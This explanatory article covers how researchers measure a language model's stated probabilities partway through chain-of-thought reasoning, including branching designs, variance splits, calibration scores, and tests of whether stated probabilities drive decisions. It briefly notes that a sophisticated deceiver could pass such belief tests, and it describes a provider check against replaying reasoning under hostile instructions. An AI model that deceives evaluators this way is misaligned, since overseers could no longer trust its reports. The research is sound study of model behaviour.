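# How a language model's beliefs change during chain-of-thought reasoning, measured by branching from a shared prefix

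## What does it mean to measure a model's belief partway through its reasoning?

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. Because a language model works by continuing text, a researcher can stop the reasoning partway, copy it, and have the model continue from each copy by stating how probable a claim is. Comparing the probabilities stated after the same reasoning with those stated after different reasoning shows how far the reasoning moved them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses this design to examine whether such a probability describes the model in general or only the model after it has written a particular argument.

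"Belief" here means what a model's outputs express, with no claim about whether the model has a mind. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the word in the same loose way, setting aside whether language models hold beliefs as people do and studying the confidence shown in the text. Smolin and Wilder infer a "latent belief", a single number estimated from many of a model's responses on one case, and use it to predict the model's other responses. Some philosophers, called interpretationists, would go further, because they hold that a system has beliefs exactly when treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic can accept every such prediction and still deny that it is evidence of belief.

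### How one question yields many chains of thought

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token is roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step, the model processes the text in its context window (the text it can use while writing) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token at random according to those probabilities (a step called sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again.

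The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, as the programming tutorial site Real Python explains, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(score / temperature). *GenAI and GraphRAG*, a course from the database company Neo4j, gives an example with three candidate words. Their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at temperature 1, 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at 0.5, and 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6% at 2. Changing the temperature changes the odds between the words but not their order. Halving it squares the odds, so going from 1 to 0.5 takes the leading word from about 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up to about 7.4 times.

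Running the same prompt repeatedly at temperature 0 often produces different texts, even though the software always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 on an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B. The runs produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 runs gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts varied because rounding in the arithmetic changes with the number of requests a server processes together. With that dependence removed, all 1,000 runs produced the same text.

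Researchers cannot choose the temperature for some of the newest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting from their requests when reasoning is on, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any value other than the default. Where researchers can choose, their settings differ. Smolin and Wilder sampled at temperature 1, while Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, sampled at 0.7 and also excluded the least likely tokens. The lower temperature and the exclusion both tend to narrow the range of chains a model writes, so the spread of answers is not directly comparable between the two experiments.

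Small differences between runs grow because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.99 at every step, the chance of writing 1,000 such tokens in a row would be only 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Most departures from this sequence change only the wording, but some change which fact or objection enters the text, and everything after that builds on it.

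A prefix is the question together with the reasoning up to a chosen point. A researcher can hold the prefix fixed and repeatedly sample what comes after it, and each independent continuation is a branch. A model's credence in a claim is the probability stated for that claim in the model's output. Smolin and Wilder distinguish a model from an instance. A model is a set of weights, the numbers set during training, which stay the same from run to run. An instance is those weights together with the text currently in the context window. Two different chains of thought on the same question therefore make two instances of one model, and their credences may differ.

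### Three readings of the same prefix

"The model's belief at this point" can refer to three different quantities.

The forced report is the simplest measure to obtain. The researcher cuts the reasoning off at the prefix and asks for an answer at once. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) do this after every sentence of a chain. They append the marker that normally ends the model's thinking and a cue that begins the final answer, then record which answer the model gives and the probability it assigns to the most likely next token. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) use multiple-choice questions, so they convert the model's scores for the letters A to D into four probabilities. Smolin and Wilder instead ask the model to write a probability as a number.

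The probability a model writes in its answer is a different measure from the probability a researcher reads from its token scores. For example, a model can have a 99% chance of writing "0.7", which makes it almost certain to report a credence of only 70%.

A forced report also interrupts the model. The cue is usually what Macar and colleagues call off-policy text, meaning text that the model would not plausibly have written itself at that point (on-policy text is text that it would). Sometimes the model keeps reasoning instead of answering. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which applies forced reports to 231 arithmetic traces, excludes such continuations because a resumed calculation is no longer a direct answer. A forced report at one prefix is evidence only about whether the model can give the correct answer at that point. The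 same paper distinguishes this from whether the answer has become stable, meaning that it stays correct at every later point tested.

A researcher estimates the continuation distribution by letting the model finish its reasoning many times from the same point. Macar and colleagues keep the sentences up to a chosen point and regenerate the rest, 100 times for each sentence in their main experiment, then count how the runs end. A researcher can summarise these outcomes by their average or by the share of runs that reach each answer. Unlike a forced report, the distribution takes into account reasoning that the model has not yet written. Boppana and colleagues note that the compute required can be prohibitive for models with hundreds of billions of parameters or for very long chains.

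A probe avoids asking the model anything. It is a small classifier that takes the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text, and predicts the answer the model will eventually give. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a very simple version for yes-or-no questions:

1. Record the activations at one fixed position, in this case the last token before the reasoning starts.
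2. Sort the training examples by the model's final answer and average the activations in each group.
3. Subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average, which gives a direction in the space of activations.
4. Score a new example by how closely its own activations line up with that direction.

This gives a score that ranks examples from "no" to "yes" but isn't a probability. To follow an answer through a long chain, Boppana and colleagues used an attention probe, because probes that looked at a single token performed near chance. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight and pools the activations across the whole prefix. They trained it on prefixes of random length, and at any point in the chain it outputs a probability for each of the four options. Each of their probes has access to only one layer, whereas a forced report can draw on every layer and a few extra steps of computation.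 In both papers, the probes are trained to predict the model's own final answer, right or wrong, so a good probe on a model that is reliably wrong will confidently predict the wrong answer.

The readings can differ. Suppose, for example, that a model is asked whether a dock strike will end before 1 March and is given a briefing that includes the history of strikes at the same port. A researcher stops its chain of thought after it has noted that talks collapsed in January and that the government has since appointed a mediator, but before it reaches the port's history.

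- **Forced report: 0.5.** The written reasoning contains one consideration on each side, and the model, asked at once, states even odds.
- **Continuation distribution: 0.7 on average.** The researcher samples 100 branches. In 80 of them the reasoning goes on to the earlier strikes, most of which ended soon after mediation began, and the final credence is 0.8. In the other 20 it dwells on the collapsed talks and ends at 0.3. The average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7.
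- **Probe: 0.8.** The researcher has trained the probe to predict whether the model will finish on the "yes" side, above one half. The briefing is already in the context window, so the activations can carry traces of the port's history before the chain mentions it. The probe's output of 0.8 is exactly right, because 80 of the 100 branches finish on that side.

All three numbers are correct. The model states 0.5 when it has to answer now, its credence averages 0.7 when it finishes reasoning, and it ends up favoring "yes" four times in five. An ideal reasoner's credences would satisfy the martingale property, which requires a present credence to equal the average of the credences the reasoner expects to hold later. By that standard, the model should already hold 0.7, and the gap between 0.5 and 0.7 would be a flaw in its reasoning that the measurements detected.

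### Why one chain is not enough

Suppose the researcher had recorded only one chain, and it was one of the 20 that ended at 0.3. The credence would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, and the researcher would naturally conclude that deliberation makes this model more doubtful about the strike. But four times in five, a single recorded chain would have shown a rise to 0.8. Taking forced reports after every sentence would not help, because they would add detail about that one chain but no information about the others the model could have produced.

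Macar and colleagues' central complaint about earlier work on reasoning models is that most of it studies one chain at a time. In one experiment, they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, whether to invite a job candidate to interview, and ran each prompt 100 times. On the eight prompts they kept, the model answered yes in 46.3% of runs on average. They chose those prompts because the answers varied, so the figure does not describe the model's typical behaviour. Still, a single run of any of these prompts would have shown only a yes or a no, with no sign that the answer varied between runs.

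Chains do not always diverge this much. Scalena and colleagues compared the provisional answers that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b passed through before its final one, using separate chains on the same competition-style mathematics problems. A typical pair of chains shared 71% of the provisional answers that appeared in either. Mathematics problems may allow fewer lines of reasoning than a hiring decision does. A researcher has to sample several chains to find out how much they diverge.

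The estimate also becomes more precise with more branches. If the true share of "yes" endings is 0.8, the standard error is 0.04 with 100 branches and about 0.18 with five. With only five branches, a model that leans strongly one way could easily look undecided.

### Scoring credences against what happens

None of these readings shows whether the strike will end by 1 March. Researchers need questions with known outcomes and a scoring rule to find out whether reasoning makes a model's credences more accurate.

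A model is well calibrated if its credences match frequencies: of all the claims to which it gives 0.7, about 70% turn out to be true. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into one number. The researcher sorts the credences into bins, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each bin the researcher takes the gap between the average credence and the share of claims that came true, ignoring its sign, and then averages the gaps across bins, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of claims in it:

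ECE = Σ (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |average credence in bin − share true in bin|

Zero is a perfect score. The measure needs many questions because a single outcome cannot show that a credence of 0.7 was miscalibrated. The result also depends somewhat on where the researcher sets the bin boundaries.

The Brier score, which He and colleagues use to measure accuracy, is the squared difference between the credence in a claim and the claim's outcome, averaged over all the claims. The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

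Suppose the dock strike ends in time. The forced report of 0.5 then has a Brier score of (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. A branch that finished at 0.8 scores 0.04 and a branch that finished at 0.3 scores 0.49, so the 100 branches score 0.13 on average. Averaging the 100 credences first gives 0.7, which scores 0.09. Averaging first can never give a worse Brier score than scoring the branches separately, whatever the outcome, so the same model will look more accurate in a study that pools branches than in one that scores each run, even on identical questions.

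Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score can also rank forecasters differently. If three of ten labor strikes end by a deadline, a forecaster who gives every strike a 0.3 chance of doing so has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.21, despite not distinguishing between the strikes. A forecaster who says 0.9 for the three that end and 0.1 for the seven that continue has a worse ECE, 0.1, but a better Brier score, 0.01. A model's calibration error can therefore fall during its reasoning without the model getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

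Both scores suit a credence about the world, but the probe's 0.8 is a probability about the model's final answer. It should therefore be scored against that answer, regardless of whether the strike ends.

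## How does branching from a shared prefix work?

A branching experiment samples from the model in two rounds. The researcher first has the model write several separate lines of reasoning about one case, then asks for a credence several times after each. Smolin and Wilder designed this procedure for stated probabilities, building on the resampling method of Macar and colleagues.

### The procedure

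1. Choose the cases. A case is one question with its background information, such as a patient's profile and the question of whether that patient has chronic kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder used 30 cases in each of three domains: kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf (is this player secretly a werewolf?) and forecasts of survey experiments.
2. Sample m reasoning prefixes for each case. The model receives the same prompt m times and each time writes out its reasoning in words. Smolin and Wilder set m at 5.
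3. Replay each prefix exactly. The researcher puts the case, the prompt and the model's own reasoning back into the context window, unchanged, as the opening of k separate conversations.
4. Sample k credences from each prefix. Every copy gets the same follow-up question, which asks for a probability between 0 and 1. The copies run as separate requests, so no answer can influence another. With k also at 5, each case yields 25 credences, and 30 cases yield 750 for each model and domain.
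5. Compare the spread. For each case, the researcher sets the differences among credences from one prefix against the differences between the averages of the prefixes.

The comparison has to be between credences about the same case. Two credences about a healthy 25-year-old will be closer to each other than to a credence about a 70-year-old with diabetes, whatever the model wrote beforehand. Pooling the cases would make differences between patients look like effects of the prefixes.

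The prompt in step 2 must not ask for a number. If a prefix ended with an estimate of 30%, the model could copy that figure into all k answers. Credences would then agree almost perfectly within each prefix, and the experiment would measure copying. The first prompt in the kidney cases asks how likely the disease is and tells the model to give its reasoning. Smolin and Wilder deliberately didn't request a probability, so that the shared text would influence the later answer without determining it. But the prompt doesn't forbid numbers, and a model asked "how likely" may give one anyway, or may write "very unlikely", which could reduce the variation in later answers nearly as much. A researcher can check for this by searching for numbers and such phrases in the prefixes, then repeating the analysis without the prefixes that contain them.

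The follow-up question in step 4 also asks the model to reason before giving a number, so each of the five credences follows its own extra reasoning. These credences are closer to samples from the continuation distribution than to forced reports, which require the model to answer at once. The spread within a prefix therefore includes differences in that extra reasoning as well as noise in the choice of a number. If the model had to give the number immediately, the spread within prefixes would probably be smaller.

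### Where a researcher can place the fork

Smolin and Wilder branch between conversation turns. After the model finishes a reply that contains its reasoning as ordinary visible text, they add a new user message that asks a question. They don't change the model's own words, and a user message is the kind of text a model normally receives at that point.

To branch partway through the reasoning, researchers cut the chain of thought before the point where the model finished. If they run the model themselves, they only need to assemble the text of the prefix. Macar and colleagues use the question, the marker that opens the model's thinking, and the first few sentences of a saved chain.

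Commercial reasoning models do much of their reasoning in a hidden block before the visible reply. This complicates even branching between turns, because if the service drops the hidden block when the next turn begins, the branches share only the visible reply.

OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning of its hosted models, although developers can request a summary. The service can carry the reasoning into the next turn in a form that developers cannot read. To branch from it, a researcher can refer back to a stored response, or resend the whole history with the reasoning encrypted, and append the same probability question in k separate requests. GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6.1 Sol can use hidden reasoning from earlier turns. Models released before GPT-5.6 leave it out by default, so the same requests would branch from the visible text alone. Each response includes the setting that applied, which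 an experimenter should record. From GPT-6.2 onwards, the service also removes hidden reasoning if a developer has edited anything before it, but not if the developer only appends a message at the end.

Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which developers send back with each turn. On Claude Fable 5.1, the service uses a signature in each block to check that the conversation before it is unchanged. Developers can add a new message at the end, but if they edit the system prompt or an earlier message, the service returns an error or, if they prefer, drops the block. Anthropic enforces this by default for accounts created since 31 August 2026 and plans to enforce it for all users on later models. It wants to stop people from taking reasoning produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under a different, possibly hostile set. Researchers can still branch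 between turns, because that requires replaying the earlier conversation exactly, but they can't move hidden reasoning from one version of a question to another where the check is enforced.

Neither company offers researchers a way to interrupt the hidden reasoning partway through and restart it. Anthropic's *Messages* reference shows Claude completing a half-written visible answer, which is called prefilling, but Anthropic's 2025 guidance allowed this only when extended thinking, its hidden-reasoning mode, was off.

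DeepSeek's hosted service returns the chain of thought as text and, in a beta feature, accepts a partial chain as the start of the model's next message, according to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*. A researcher can therefore save a chain, cut it after any sentence and continue it as many times as the budget allows. The temperature setting has no effect in thinking mode, so the researcher can't control how much the continuations vary. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the company's open-weight gpt-oss models also expose their raw reasoning, but its hosted models will not "for the time being".

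A researcher who wants several fork points on a closed model could ask it to reason through one consideration per turn, then branch at the end of any turn. The model might reason differently with that instruction than without it, and some of its reasoning would still be hidden.

### Splitting the variance

Smolin and Wilder measure clustering with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which they define as the fraction of the variance within a case that is due to the shared prefix. They give no formula. The derivations and worked figures below apply textbook statistics to their design and do not come from their paper or any other cited work.

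Take one case and write p for a credence sampled after prefix i. Let μᵢ be the average credence that prefix i would produce over an unlimited number of samples. The law of total variance splits the variance of p into two parts:

Var(p) = Var(μᵢ) + E[Var(p | prefix i)] = σ²_B + σ²_W

σ²_B is the variance of the true average credence across prefixes, and σ²_W is the variance within a prefix, averaged over prefixes. The ICC is the share of total variance that lies between prefixes, σ²_B / (σ²_B + σ²_W). It is also the correlation between two credences sampled from the same prefix. It equals 0 when all prefixes have the same average, and 1 when all credences sampled from the same prefix are identical but differ from prefix to prefix.

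The true averages are unknown, and the average of k credences is only a noisy estimate of each. Even if every μᵢ were the same, the observed averages would still scatter with a variance of σ²_W / k. The usual estimator removes this noise with the help of two quantities called mean squares:

MSW = (sum of squared distances of credences from their own prefix's average) / (m(k − 1))

MSB = k × (sum of squared distances of prefix averages from the overall average) / (m − 1)

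MSW estimates σ²_W. MSB comes out on average at σ²_W + kσ²_B, because an observed prefix average has variance σ²_B + σ²_W / k and the formula multiplies this by k. So (MSB − MSW) / k estimates σ²_B. Putting both estimates into the definition of the ICC and simplifying gives

ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSW)

For example, suppose a researcher samples three prefixes on one case and three credences from each.

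| Prefix | Credences | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 | 0.35 |

The overall average is 0.35. The three prefix averages are 0.10 below it, 0.10 above it and equal to it, so their squared distances from it add up to 0.02. Multiplying by k = 3 gives a between-prefix sum of squares of 0.06. Within each prefix, the squared distances from the prefix average also add up to 0.02, so the within-prefix sum of squares over the three prefixes is 0.06. The raw between-prefix share is therefore 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.06) = 0.50.

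MSB is 0.06 / 2 = 0.03 and MSW is 0.06 / 6 = 0.01, so the ICC is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.03 + 2 × 0.01) = 0.40. The raw share is higher because it counts noise in the three averages as an effect of the reasoning.

### Why the correction matters in small samples

If the prefixes have no effect, the prefix labels on the mk credences are arbitrary, and shuffling the labels gives an average raw share of (m − 1) / (mk − 1). With 5 prefixes and 5 credences from each, that is 4/24, or 1/6, so a researcher who relied on the raw share would, on average, attribute 17% of the variance to reasoning that made no difference. The three-by-three example has a chance level of 2/8, or 0.25, so its raw share of 0.50 is weaker evidence of a prefix effect than it looks. If the credences were normally distributed, a share at least that high would occur in one in eight experiments with no prefix effect.

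In a five-by-five design, a raw share R converts to an ICC of (6R − 1) / (R + 4). A raw share of 0.50 becomes 0.44, so the coefficients Smolin and Wilder report, which are typically around 0.5, would change little if they turned out to be raw shares. A small coefficient could fall almost to zero, since a raw share of 0.20 becomes 0.05.

Estimates for single cases are also rough. With no prefix effect and normally distributed credences, ICC estimates from a five-by-five design vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Averaging over 30 cases reduces this to about 0.03, if the researcher keeps negative estimates, which can be as low as −0.25. Replacing them with zero would restore part of the upward bias that the formula removes.

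Averaging single-case estimates leaves a smaller bias in the other direction. If the true ICC were 0.5 in every case, estimates from this design would average about 0.43, because each is a ratio of two noisy quantities. A researcher can avoid most of this bias by summing the mean squares over all the cases before taking the ratio. The combined estimate depends mainly on the cases where credences vary most, whereas an average of separate ICCs weights every case equally.

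### Movement that the ICC misses

The ICC compares credences after reasoning only with one another, so it contains no information about the credence the model started from. Call that starting credence p₀. The mean squared movement from it is

E[(μᵢ − p₀)²] = Var(μᵢ) + (μ̄ − p₀)²

where μ̄ is the average of μᵢ over prefixes. The mean squared movement is therefore the between-prefix variance plus the square of the average shift. Since a square cannot be negative, the between-prefix variance is only a lower bound on how far the reasoning moved the credence.

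In the worked example, starting credences of 0.35 and 0.15 fit the same nine numbers. For simplicity, the table treats the three prefix averages as exact.

| Starting credence | Movement to A, B and C | Between-prefix variance | Squared average shift | Mean squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | −0.10, +0.10, 0 | 0.0067 | 0 | 0.0067 |
| 0.15 | +0.10, +0.30, +0.20 | 0.0067 | 0.0400 | 0.0467 |

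The ICC is 0.40 in both rows, but the mean squared movement is seven times as large in the second. The typical movement (the square root of the mean squared movement) is about 8 percentage points from a start of 0.35 and about 22 from a start of 0.15.

A model's credence could change a lot even with an ICC of zero. If every chain of thought mentioned the same decisive symptom and the credence rose from 0.15 to 0.60 each time, it would be the same after every prefix. If the model instead starts exactly at the average of its later credences, the between-prefix variance captures all of the movement. A reasoner with the martingale property always starts at that average.

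Measuring the shift requires a credence from before the reasoning. Smolin and Wilder's probability question asks the model to reason first, so a researcher would have to change it to ask for a number immediately, both on copies that contain only the case and on copies that contain a prefix. Otherwise, on the copies without a prefix, the model would report a credence that reasoning had already changed. The researcher should also subtract MSW / k from the observed mean squared movement, because noise in the prefix averages inflates it, and correct similarly for noise in the starting credence.

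The ICC also doesn't measure how large the differences between prefixes are in absolute terms. If one prefix always leads to 0.50, another to 0.51 and a third to 0.52, the ICC is 1, its highest possible value, but few decisions would depend on a difference of two percentage points. Reporting the between-prefix standard deviation in percentage points alongside the ICC would show the size of the differences. That standard deviation is about 8 points in the worked example. If the model gives the same number in all 25 answers, both variances are zero and the ICC is undefined, even though this is good evidence that the choice of prefix made little difference.

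### Forks at several depths

A single fork measures how much of the spread depends on the reasoning up to one point. To find out where in the chain the differences arise, a researcher has to fork at several depths. Let p_final be the credence the model states when it has finished a chain, and let the prefix at t be the question plus the first t sentences. The share of the final variance fixed by depth t is

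S(t) = Var(E[p_final | prefix at t]) / Var(p_final)

At t = 0 every chain has the same prefix, namely the question, so S(0) = 0. At the end of the chain the credence is already on the page and S = 1. In between, S can only stay level or rise, because each longer prefix contains the shorter one:

Var(E[p_final | prefix at t + 1]) = Var(E[p_final | prefix at t]) + E[Var(E[p_final | prefix at t + 1] | prefix at t)]

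The added term is an average of variances, so it cannot be negative. Chains therefore cannot become less settled on average as they go on, but a single chain can, for instance when the model detects an error and starts again.

Suppose that, in a version of the dock strike question, half of the model's chains open with the mediator and half with the collapsed talks. Of those that open with the mediator, 80% finish at 0.8 and 20% at 0.3, for an average of 0.7. Of those that open with the collapsed talks, 20% finish at 0.8 and 80% at 0.3, for an average of 0.4. Overall, half of the chains finish at 0.8 and half at 0.3, which is a variance of 0.0625. The two averages, 0.7 and 0.4, have a variance of 0.0225. The opening therefore accounts for 0.0225 / 0.0625, or 36%, of the final variance, and the rest of the chain accounts for the other 64%.

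Forced reports cannot replace the completed continuations in this calculation. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) points out that the model may need a certain sentence to get the answer but write it late in nearly every chain. Answers forced before that sentence will be poor even if the final answer is almost certain.

When the model continues its own prefixes under the same settings, the final credences pooled over all prefixes should have the same distribution at every depth, apart from sampling error. A clear difference between depths would suggest that cutting and restarting the chain had changed the model's behavior. This check works only if the researcher counts depth from the start of the chain, because the position of a "halfway" cut depends on the original chain's length, and the new chain may be longer or shorter.

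### The cost in samples

In their main branching experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 150 prefixes and collected 750 credences for each model and domain. In a further experiment, they sampled 20 prefixes per case and asked 16 different questions after each, for a total of 9,600 answers per model and domain. All of these answers came from branches at a single depth.

Under the usual large-sample formula, if the total number of credences per case is fixed, about 1 + 1/ICC credences per prefix give the most precise estimate of the ICC. That is three credences per prefix if the true ICC is 0.5. For one case, eight prefixes with three credences each would give a standard error of about 0.22, compared with about 0.24 for five prefixes with five credences each. The gain is small and each extra prefix requires a new stretch of reasoning, so the five-by-five design is a reasonable compromise.

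Testing more depths requires more continuations. Five depths, with five prefixes at each depth and five continuations from each prefix, would take 3,750 continuations for 30 cases. The researcher can generate fewer chains by cutting the same five at every depth, but the model still has to write almost the whole chain again for each fork near the beginning. Reading the shared text takes less computation when it is reused, since Anthropic and other providers let developers reuse stored computation for an unchanged prefix.

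Branching at very fine spacing requires a lot of sampling. Bogdan and colleagues resampled 100 times from every sentence of 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems, using a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, which implies roughly 14,400 continuations per solution. If a typical continuation replaced half of the chain, that would be about 30 million tokens per solution. Those tokens would show how the likely answer changes along only one chain. Estimating S(t) requires several different prefixes at each depth, because S(t) depends on how much the chains differ from one another. It would take fewer samples to begin with three or four widely spaced depths and add more only between the two where S rises most.

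## Do different lines of reasoning leave the same model with different credences?

Different lines of reasoning led to different credences in both of the models whose reasoning Smolin and Wilder branched. About half of the variance in a model's credences on a single case came from which line of reasoning it had written first. The earlier parts of the study examine whether the probability a model states is related to what it decides, and the branching result would mean little if it were not.

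### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder asked each of nine models 16 questions about 500 cases in each of three domains. The kidney cases are patient profiles from a US national health survey. The Werewolf cases are transcripts of games between language models, cut off at a certain turn and limited to what one non-werewolf player could see. In the third domain, the model reads the materials from two conditions of a survey experiment and judges whether the average response was higher in condition A than in B.

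Three of the questions ask how probable the claim is, and the model answers with a number, one of five ranges, or a point on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 ask for a decision. One asks for it directly, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease, and the other 12 present four levels of stakes in three framings. At one level, for example, the first framing tells the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 10%. The second offers a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. The third states that a missed case costs 9 times as much as an unnecessary screening. Anyone who maximizes expected points or minimizes expected cost should switch from no to yes at the same probability in all three. A bet that gains r points or loses 1 has a threshold of 1/(r + 1), so the four values of r (2, 4,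 9 and 19) give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

Their statistical model assumes one hidden number z between 0 and 1 for each case, the latent belief, and treats all 16 answers as noisy signs of it. A stated probability a follows a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1:

a ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

The average of this distribution is z. The parameter φ controls how closely the stated probabilities gather around z, since their standard deviation is √(z(1 − z)/(φ + 1)). If z is 0.2, the standard deviation is about 9 percentage points with φ at 20 and about 3 points with φ at 200. The formula for yes-or-no decision j is

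logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(z / (1 − z)). The chance of a yes rises with z and passes one half where logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. This point is the model's own threshold for that decision, whatever threshold the prompt implies. A larger βⱼ makes the switch sharper. Suppose a model's threshold for screening is 0.10. With βⱼ at 2, it screens 84% of the time when z is 0.20 and 18% of the time when z is 0.05. With βⱼ at 8, the figures are 99.8% and 0.3%, which is close to a fixed rule. A similar formula covers the two questions with five options.

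Without such restrictions, a single number could encode almost any pattern of answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore allowed only curves that rise with z, as they should if z is a degree of belief. They estimated the parameters on about two thirds of the cases and tested them on a fifth they had set aside. For each test case, they inferred z from the model's decisions and predicted its three probability reports, then inferred z from the reports and predicted the decisions.

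They scored the predictions with the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60 to 90% of the variance in the models' answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or using more flexible curves made no detectable difference. Predictions for the best models also remained accurate when the researchers estimated the parameters on two framings or two domains and predicted decisions in the third.

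Each prompt contains the whole case and asks the model to reason before it answers, so the 16 answers on a case come from 16 separate chains of thought. The z inferred from these answers is effectively an average over the chains, and differences between chains count as noise. If this noise were large compared with the differences between cases, the strongest models could not be this predictable.

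### How much one stated probability reveals

Measuring a belief after every prefix with sixteen answers per case would take many queries, so Smolin and Wilder checked how much predictive power remains if an observer infers z from the numerical probability alone. They compared how far each prediction's concordance exceeds the chance level of 0.5. For example, if the other answers together give a concordance of 0.90 and the probability alone gives 0.86, the probability retains 0.36/0.40, or 90%, of the predictive power.

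The summary retained more than 90% for the best models. It was considerably worse for weak models, and for several of them the gap was largest in the survey-experiment domain.

A model's stated probability can be informative without matching the decision that should go with it. Weaker models acted on different thresholds in the three framings, even though the stakes were identical. They often accepted a bet only at a higher latent belief than the one at which they made the equivalent decision in another framing, which might be a kind of risk aversion. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder chose to illustrate this, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions. A weak model's stated probability of 30% therefore helps to rank that case among others but is a poor guide to what the model will do if told to act at a threshold of 20%.

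### When a stated probability is the belief behind a decision

A stated probability might be accurate and well calibrated without having any role in the model's choices. In earlier work, also with Wilder as a co-author, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, derive two conditions that a report has to meet if it is the belief behind a decision. They don't assume that they know what the model wants, or that it always picks the best action. They consider any agent that chooses its action probabilities q by maximizing

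Σ qₐ × [p × u(a, 1) + (1 − p) × u(a, 0)] − C(q)

Here p is the agent's belief that a condition is present, u(a, 1) and u(a, 0) are the values of action a with and without the condition, and C is a penalty that makes the agent's choices partly random or pulls them toward a default policy. The class includes most standard economic models of imperfect choice.

Such an agent's belief must include any information about the outcome that the agent uses to choose. Among patients to whom a model assigns the same probability of illness, its decisions should therefore not help predict who is ill. If the patients it chooses to diagnose are ill more often than the others with the same stated probability, its decisions contain information that the stated probability does not.

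An agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would meet this requirement, so the actions must also depend on the reports. As p rises, the choices must shift toward actions that are worth relatively more when the condition is present. If the model can only answer yes or no, the probability of a yes must not fall as p rises. If it can also defer the diagnosis, the share of deferrals may rise and then fall, as long as the choices overall still shift toward those actions.

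When both conditions hold, the model's behavior is indistinguishable from that of some agent in this class who really believes the reported probabilities. Yamin and colleagues conclude only that the reports have not been refuted, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also meet both conditions.

They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, with 200 patients per task and five repetitions. The first condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure the size of the failure, they predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1. The intervals for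 DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning included zero. Only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task violated the second condition. Of the other 15 combinations, 9 showed a clear shift in the right direction and 6 were compatible with a weak one.

Differences between chains of thought could account for some of the failures. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate contexts so that neither could influence the other. But if different chains lead to different credences, the instance that reported the probability may not have held the same credence as the instance that decided. In an invented example, two groups of patients are equally common, with true risks of 10% and 50%. A model's chains end at 0.1 or 0.3 for the first group and at 0.3 or 0.5 for the second, with equal odds, and every instance diagnoses the condition if its own credence is at least 0.4.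 Among patients for whom one chain reported 0.3, half belong to each group. If a second chain diagnoses the condition, the patient must be in the second group and has a 50% risk. If it does not, the risk is about 23%. The decision therefore adds information about the risk beyond the reported credence, even though every instance acted on the credence it held.

Combining many answers should reduce this problem. Smolin and Wilder ran a related check on the latent belief inferred from all 16 answers, and the remaining violation was below 5% in relative terms for highly capable models. The two results are not directly comparable because Smolin and Wilder used different models, tasks and measures. They also inferred the latent belief partly from the decisions being tested. A more direct remedy would be to ask for the report and the decision on separate copies of the same prefix, so that both answers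 start from the same reasoning and neither copy contains the other's answer.

The probabilities that guide a model's decisions can still violate the rules of probability. Yamin and colleagues also asked models for the probability of disease with one patient attribute withheld, and for the probability given each possible value of that attribute. The probability with the attribute withheld should equal the average of the others, weighted by how likely each value is. The models' answers typically deviated from this equality by substantially more than a statistical baseline's did, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

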